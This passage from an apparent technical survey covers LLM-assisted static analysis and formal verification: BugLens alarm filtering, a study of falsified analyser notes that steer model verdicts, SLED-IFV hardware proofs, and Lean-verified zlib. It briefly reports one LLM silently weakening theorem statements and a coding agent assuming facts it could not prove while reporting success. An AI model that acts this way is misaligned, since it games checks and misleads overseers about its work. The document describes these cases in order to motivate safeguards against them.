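Filters like this are popular because analysers raise so many alarms. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) describe a program that stores a visitor's text in a table under one key, then runs a command using harmless text stored under another. The visitor's text never reaches the command, but CodeQL and Semgrep both report a command injection because they don't track which key holds which value. On a sample of real Java code, the best coding agent that Xiong and Zhang tested recognised 93.3% of CodeQL's false alarms.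 They warn, though, that aggressive filtering can suppress real vulnerabilities.

The effect on misses is easy to write down:

**recall after filtering = analyser's recall × share of its real findings that the filter keeps.**

If the analyser is sound, the first factor is 100%, and every miss comes from the filter.

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, describe BugLens, a 2025 filter for alarms about untrusted data in the kernel. The model first assumes that an attacker can give the data any value, and ignores all checks in the code. If even that would do no harm, BugLens dismisses the alarm. Otherwise the model collects the checks on the way to the sink, works out when each one applies, and decides whether a harmful value can still get through. A simplified example of such a check is

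`if (config && num > ARR_SIZE) num = ARR_SIZE;`

The line limits `num` only when `config` is set. A model that treats the limit as unconditional will dismiss a real bug.

The static analyser Suture raised 251 alarms on Android's kernel drivers, of which 24 were real, a precision of 0.10. BugLens filtered these alarms using OpenAI's o3-mini, taking the majority of several answers. It kept all 24 real alarms and reduced the false ones from 227 to 9, raising precision to 0.72.

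BugLens kept all 24 real findings, which is a good result, but only 20 of them tested whether it loses real bugs. Human reviewers had already recognised those 20. Li and colleagues added the other four after BugLens kept them and a second look showed that they were real. A real bug that both BugLens and the reviewers dismissed would not be on the list. Keeping 20 out of 20 is compatible with a loss rate of up to 14%. The evidence is also weaker because Li and colleagues designed part of the procedure after seeing why the model dismissed real bugs, and chose o3-mini because it did best among six models.

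The other five did worse on a subset of 120 alarms, 22 of them real. The table compares BugLens with a simple prompt asking whether the alarm is a real vulnerability:

| Model | Real bugs lost, simple prompt | False alarms kept, simple prompt | Real bugs lost, BugLens | False alarms kept, BugLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
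| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BugLens kept far fewer false alarms than the simple prompt but missed 13 real bugs instead of one. Its F1 score was still higher, at 0.54 compared with 0.44. F1 is a poor guide for anyone who wants to rely on a clean report, because fewer false alarms can offset more missed bugs.

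Newer models have the same problem. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on BugLens, tested it again on 200 kernel alarms, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. They counted any error that can occur as a bug, whether or not it threatens security, and switched off BugLens's step for judging harm. With GPT-5.5, BugLens dismissed 127 of the 160 false alarms, but also 14 of the 40 real bugs. Across four models, it missed between 4 and 17 bugs. Codex, also using GPT-5.5 and with access to the whole kernel source, missed 18, and still missed 11 when prompted to prioritise avoiding misses.

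Dismissing an alarm is hard because, as with a clean report, the model has to rule out every execution that triggers the error. An earlier LLM filter, presumably BugLens, and human reviewers both wrongly dismissed an alarm about one of the kernel bugs. In that bug, a driver rejects a user's number if it is greater than 16, then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The number is a signed 64-bit integer, and the driver copies it into a 32-bit variable after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but the copy turns it into 17, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

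### When the model reads the analyser's notes

Some tools put the analyser's output into the prompt and leave the verdict to the model. In *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026), ZhiHong Liu and Shuyao Gao tested how models treat this output. They wrote an analyser for C and C++ that lists the risky operations in a function. For each one, it notes which conditions the code guarantees at that point (assurances) and which it doesn't (concerns).

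Liu and Gao then falsified the notes. For a vulnerable function, they replaced a concern with an assurance that the missing check exists. According to one such note, line 12 makes sure a number isn't negative, but that line contains only `return -1;`. For a fixed function, they added a false alarm, typically that the check the developers had added was missing. A model can refute either kind of note by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference would come from the notes' content and not from drawing attention to a particular line.

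The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from PrimeVul and eleven model configurations from four companies, for a total of 16,572 audits. (Most configurations saw only some of the pairs, and most comparisons of true and false notes used 83 vulnerable and 67 fixed functions.)

Giving the models all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the pilot on 30 pairs described earlier, true notes presented as a checklist reduced the number of correctly judged pairs from 10 to five or six, because the model judged more functions safe after working through the list.

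False assurances lowered accuracy more than false alarms did. Deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later had significant drops, of 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. On fixed functions, they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

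Accuracy can hide this effect, since a model that already flags nearly every function has little room to move when it reads a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

**assurance shift = P("safe" | false assurance) − P("safe" | true notes)**

**alarm shift = P("vulnerable" | false alarm) − P("vulnerable" | true notes)**

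The assurance shift is measured on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. For the seven later models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06, so false alarms moved verdicts slightly away from "vulnerable". The mean difference between the two shifts was 0.16, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction and planned analysis before running those models.

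The models often failed to check false assurances that they were able to refute. In its ordinary audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, though the counting method somewhat understates both figures. When a separate prompt told it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. The model seems more likely to look for a check when a claim says it is missing than when a claim says it exists.

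Liu and Gao tried changing the prompt to present assurances as claims that still need checking. This raised detection by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose the wording, but on new functions the gain was 8 points and not significant. Adding a separate call before the audit worked better. It checks every note and lists the refuted ones as contradicted by the code. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. Detection by a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

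Even with the extra call, deepseek-chat missed a third of the vulnerable functions. The check also rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns, so a tool that deleted whatever the check rejected could lose real warnings.

The study gave models isolated C and C++ functions, mostly no longer than 150 lines, and ran most of the models with extended reasoning off, so a coding agent might do better. But Liu and Gao made their false assurances easy to refute, and a real one might be harder to refute because it depends on code in another file. They also wrote the analyser themselves, so a commercial tool's notes might have a different effect.

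If these results carry over, a sound analyser is a good source of notes. Its assurances are true as long as its assumptions hold, and most of its errors are false alarms, which these models handled well. But the model can overrule a correct warning. Li and colleagues tested this on the 200 kernel alarms. They gave GPT-5.5 the results of Eva, the Frama-C plug-in that met NIST's criteria, and let the model make the final decision. It dismissed four real bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases it reasoned wrongly about how C handles integers, and in the fourth it discounted Eva's alarm. It also removed 98 false alarms, slightly fewer than the 102 removed using Eva's results alone.

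### Where a model's errors do harm

How much harm an error does depends on how the rest of the tool handles it. In RepoAudit, a model's answer in the wrong format could make the tool miss a bug, because it couldn't read the flow the answer described. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes an alarm filter that instead keeps the whole batch of alarms if the call to the model fails, takes too long or returns something unreadable. Such a failure leaves more false alarms to read, without hiding any real ones.

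That rule covers only failures that the tool can recognise, so it doesn't help when the model returns a well-formed but wrong answer. To protect against those errors, a designer has to restrict what the model decides. For example, if the model only sorts alarms by urgency, a developer who reads the whole list will still see every alarm.

The table gives the cost of each kind of error, assuming that no later step corrects it. Labelling sanitisers, the functions that make data safe, works in the opposite direction from labelling sources, because an extra label there removes flows. (IRIS leaves sanitisers to CodeQL.)

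| What the model decides | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions are sources or sinks | Omits a real one | Misses every flow that depends on it |
| | Adds a harmless one | False alarms |
| Which functions make data safe | Adds one that doesn't | Misses |
| | Omits one that does | False alarms |
| Which alarms to dismiss | Dismisses a real bug | Miss |
| | Keeps a false alarm | False alarm |
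| The verdict, after reading notes | Believes a false assurance or overrules a correct warning | Miss |
| | Believes a false alarm | False alarm |
| The order in which people read the alarms | Puts a real bug last | Only time, if they read them all |
| Which fact a prover should try to prove next | Suggests a false or useless one | Only time |

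## Can an LLM help to prove that no violation exists?

A language model can take part in a sound audit if it only suggests what a prover should try next, and a conventional program alone checks the finished proof by fixed rules. Finding a proof often takes guesswork, which the model can supply. A bad guess wastes time but can't hide a violation. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls this combination "a marriage made in heaven". Donaldson had largely given up proofs for fuzzing a decade earlier because proofs didn't scale to large programs.

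Dai and colleagues built SLED-IFV on this principle. It starts from self-composition, with two copies of a circuit whose outputs must always match. Claude Opus 4.7 suggests how to make the proof easier, either by replacing a complicated part of the circuit with a simpler summary or by adding facts about how the two copies relate. It also writes the files the proof needs. An ordinary program, the controller, rejects files that change something they shouldn't, and the model checker ABC has to prove the rest. LLM-IFT has no such step, so its result is the language model's verdict alone.

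### Replacing a hard part with a summary

Chips often protect secrets by masking. Instead of storing a secret bit a, the chip stores two bits, a0 and a1, whose XOR is a. Each is random on its own, so an attacker who measures only one of them learns nothing. Multiplying two masked bits without ever putting a or b on a wire takes some care. In simplified form, with r as a fresh random bit and `&` for "and", the circuit computes

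`p0 = (a0 & b0) ^ ((a0 & b1) ^ r)`

`p1 = (a1 & b1) ^ ((a1 & b0) ^ r)`

In the XOR of p0 and p1, r cancels out, and what remains equals a & b.

One of the SLED-IFV test cases is a larger multiplier of this kind. The source is the masking, not the secret. Both copies receive the same a and b but split them differently and use different random bits. The proof has to show that the product is still the same. A model checker can get stuck on the internal bits, while a person might notice that the proof needs only one fact about the multiplier, p0 ^ p1 = a & b.

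Claude's task is to notice such facts. It proposes the fact as a law C for the module M, and writes a summary of M that may output anything the law allows. When a & b is 1, for example, the summary may output 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The model checker then has to prove two claims:

**The real module M always obeys C.**

**With the summary in place of M, the outputs of the two copies always match.**

Together, the two claims imply that the outputs of the real circuit always match. By the first claim, the summary allows everything the real module can do, so every pair of runs of the real circuit is also a possible pair of runs of the circuit with the summary. By the second claim, no such pair has different outputs. Without the first proof, the law might be false, and the summary might leave out the behaviour that leaks.

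The argument works only if the summary chooses its outputs separately in each copy. Suppose a module outputs a key bit, and the law allows any output. If both copies had to choose the same output, the proof would miss the leak. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) describe a similar problem in *Granite*, a method for proving that a processor's timing reveals no secrets. A specification may leave open when a processor responds to an interrupt, a signal that diverts it from its current work. A processor that responds immediately only when a secret bit is 1 meets that specification but leaks the bit.

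The second proof can fail even if the circuit doesn't leak. Suppose Claude had proposed a weaker law, that p0 ^ p1 is 0 whenever a is 0. The real multiplier satisfies it, so the first proof succeeds. But when a and b are both 1, the law allows a product of 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The model checker returns this as a counterexample, although the real multiplier never behaves that way. SLED-IFV sends the failure back to Claude, which can, for example, strengthen the law or choose a different module.

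### Adding facts about the two copies

Some proofs are hard because the model checker lacks information about which parts of the two copies stay equal. For example, a circuit might count clock cycles in a register and raise a signal called `done` when the count reaches ten. We want to prove that `done` always matches in the two copies. If we know only that `done` is 0 in both copies now, one counter might be at nine and the other at four, and `done` would then rise in only one copy. If we also know that the counters match, the proof is easy, because equal counters stay equal and raise `done` in the same cycle.

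Claude proposes facts like "the counters match", usually about registers that control the computation and don't depend on the secret. The model checker has to prove, on the real circuit, that

**in every cycle, the outputs match and the proposed facts hold.**

This includes the original claim, so the proof never relies on an unproved suggestion. If Claude wrongly proposes that two registers match when they hold different keys, the proof fails even if the circuit is clean, but this only wastes time.

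The controller also rejects new assumptions and any change to the original claim. These checks are necessary because models sometimes make such changes. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an LLM that silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a coding agent that couldn't prove some of the required facts, told the prover to assume them, and reported success. In such cases, the prover can work correctly even though the original claim remains unproved.

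### Two proofs that must fail

A faulty set-up can make a proof succeed for the wrong reason, so SLED-IFV also attempts two proofs that ought to fail.

One test is to give the model checker a deliberately false law. For the multiplier, this could be that p0 ^ p1 is always the opposite of a & b. The model checker should return a counterexample. If it "proves" the false law, its proof of the real law is worthless too. The assumptions may contradict each other, or the set-up may check the law only when some signal is on, and that signal never turns on.

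The other uses the deliberately leaky design mentioned earlier. If the model checker doesn't find the leak, the set-up may have given both copies the same secret by mistake, so no leak could make their outputs differ. The set-up might also compare the outputs at the wrong time or contain an assumption that rules out every leak.

These proofs failed, as they should, in all nine of Dai and colleagues' test cases. But a control test catches only mistakes that would also hide the planted error. Suppose someone wrongly assumes that x is never 0xDEADC0DE, the value that triggers the example circuit's leak. If the version with the planted error outputs a key bit when x is 7, the model checker finds that leak, and the set-up passes the test despite the wrong assumption. Claude also writes the control tests, subject to the controller's checks, so it could overlook the same problem in both the test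 and the proof.

### Nine hardware proofs

The table gives the model checker's running time with and without Claude's proposals:

| Circuit | Claude's proposal | Plain proof | Proof with the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | summary | 39 s | 0.8 s |
| Floating-point divider | summary | 281 s | 7 s |
| Masked adder | summary | 1,224 s | 2 s |
| Masked step of the Keccak hash function | summary | 1,459 s | 59 s |
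| PicoRV32 processor | matching facts | 212 s | 58 s |
| Ibex processor | matching facts | unfinished after 12 hours | 56 s |
| HMAC (message authentication) circuit | matching facts | 502 s | 22 s |
| HMAC circuit, second check | matching facts | 8,020 s | 26 s |
| Small cipher | both | unfinished after 12 hours | 14 s |

The largest measured speed-up was 603-fold, for the masked adder. The small cipher needed both the summary and the matching facts. With only one of them, its proof was still unfinished after 12 hours.

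These times exclude the roughly 25 seconds Claude took per attempt and the model checker's time on rejected proposals. Most cases took between one and four attempts. Even a single attempt would use up most of the 38 seconds saved on the masked multiplier, but the extra time hardly matters for the two proofs that hadn't finished in 12 hours.

To see what happens when the proposals are worse, Dai and colleagues also tested the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its first proposal led to an accepted proof in six of the nine cases. In the other three, it picked the wrong part of the circuit and succeeded only after feedback from the failed proofs. In another test, Sonnet had to recognise designs that leaked or were already easy to prove. It was correct in only 6 of 30 attempts, but in all 30 once it received the results of some quick solver runs. An auditor that relied on Sonnet's judgement alone would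 have performed poorly. In SLED-IFV, the model's mistakes could delay a proof but could not produce a false one.

Nine successes in nine attempts is a small test. By the earlier formula, the method could still fail to find a proof for 28% of similar designs. That figure doesn't measure how often a proof is wrong. LLM-IFT's perfect score was the main evidence that its clean reports were correct, whereas each of SLED-IFV's nine proofs would be just as strong if the other eight attempts had failed.

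### Why the leaking circuit can't pass

The example circuit outputs k[0] when x is 0xDEADC0DE and x + 1 otherwise. Suppose Claude overlooks the exception and proposes the law y = x + 1. The model checker tries to prove this on the real circuit and returns x = 0xDEADC0DE as a counterexample. Claude could then weaken the law to "y = x + 1 unless x is 0xDEADC0DE". The real circuit satisfies that law, but the summary may output anything at that value, so the two copies can differ and the second proof fails.

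No other law would work either. The real circuit can produce both runs in the first section, which have the same x but different keys and outputs. If a law rules out either run, it is false and the first proof fails. If it allows both, the summary allows them too, and the second proof fails. Adding facts about the two copies doesn't help, because the model checker must prove them together with the claim that the outputs match, and that claim is false.

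The repaired circuit outputs only x + 1, so the law y = x + 1 is true for it. Both copies receive the same x, so the second proof is immediate.

### A compression library proved in Lean

Models can also write the whole proof. Lean is a programming language in which people can state theorems about their programs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of each proof. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude translated zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean with little human guidance. The translation passed the library's existing tests, and Claude proved several theorems about it. The main one is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

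**decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.**

The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. The kernel accepted the proof, so nobody needs to trust Claude's reasoning. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that several LLMs took about 20 minutes to prove detailed properties of one part of another decompression program.

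kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent looked for bugs in the verified library, lean-zip, without knowing that anyone had proved theorems about it. The agent ran the library 105,823,818 times on generated inputs over about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two flaws elsewhere.

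One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A 156-byte ZIP file could list its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. The program didn't check this size, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but on a 64-bit machine this sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them, which can overwrite other memory. Theorems about Lean programs assume that the runtime works, so none of them could have revealed this bug.

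The main theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send the decompressor anything. The theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, though the library's tests rule that out.

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A second, independently written checker had a different bug instead, and one person showed that a single fake proof could exploit both. These bugs alone don't make Lean-zip's theorem doubtful, but anyone who accepts proofs from an untrusted source should recheck them with the corrected versions.

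### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the sinks in the policy. The Ibex proof shows that one protected word of memory doesn't affect the processor's memory accesses. If the same word also reached a debug port, the proof would still be valid. A language model could help by suggesting sinks that the policy omits, since an unnecessary suggestion only adds something to prove. But the model checker can't detect a missing sink.

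Security software has the same problem. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp reports that coding agents wrote a large collection of security programs, about which a prover established 49,280 facts. One program, for the SSH remote-login protocol, combined two inputs to its encryption keys in the wrong order. The prover accepted it because nobody had specified the correct order as a property to prove. The mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

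Wrong assumptions are just as dangerous. The Ibex proof assumes that the processor runs a fixed program written in constant-time style, so it doesn't cover other programs. Lau and colleagues point to HACL*, a formally verified cryptographic library whose proofs assume that multiplying two integers always takes the same time. On some ARM and i386 processors, the time depends on the integers' values.

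An RTL description also leaves out much of the physical chip. Masking is meant to keep attackers from learning secrets by measuring power consumption, but the proof about the masked multiplier shows only that the masks don't change the product. Lau and colleagues say their processor proof covers the cycle in which each output appears, but not timing within a cycle, power consumption or physical tampering. A language model may notice something that such a proof doesn't cover. For example, the AES Trojan that LLM-IFT traced leaks the key through a physical signal, and a proof about the circuit's other outputs wouldn't detect the leak.

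Bugs in the solver can make a proof wrong even if the policy and assumptions are right. A solver that reports that a formula can be true can supply values to check, but a report that the formula can never be true leaves nothing to check, just like a clean report from an LLM auditor. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found four solvers that sometimes wrongly reported that a formula could never be true. One of them, the widely used z3, reported that no set B could contain 0, have only members from 0 to 3, and have four members when combined with itself, although {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions.

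A solver can guard against such errors by writing out its reasoning as a certificate for a separate program to check. Philipp found bugs in three of these checkers too, one of which accepted a final step with no justification. Another solver produced valid certificates for the wrong problem because it ignored some of the commands in its input. Philipp's remedy is to use checkers that have been proved correct, usually two for each kind of certificate, and to check that the certificate matches the original input. ABC isn't among the tools in which Philipp found bugs, but SLED-IFV depends on it, as well as on Yosys and sv2v, which translate the circuit into a form ABC can read.

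Finally, the proof may never finish. Donaldson points out that a prover can keep refining a summary indefinitely, ruling out one false counterexample after another. If SLED-IFV has no proof after a fixed number of attempts, it stops and leaves the circuit unresolved. The floating-point multiplier that the earlier methods failed on is a likely candidate for this outcome. Dai and colleagues suspect that the problem is its wide arithmetic, not missing facts about when the two copies match. A good summary of the arithmetic might therefore help, but we don't know whether Claude could find one, because the multiplier isn't among SLED-IFV's nine test cases.
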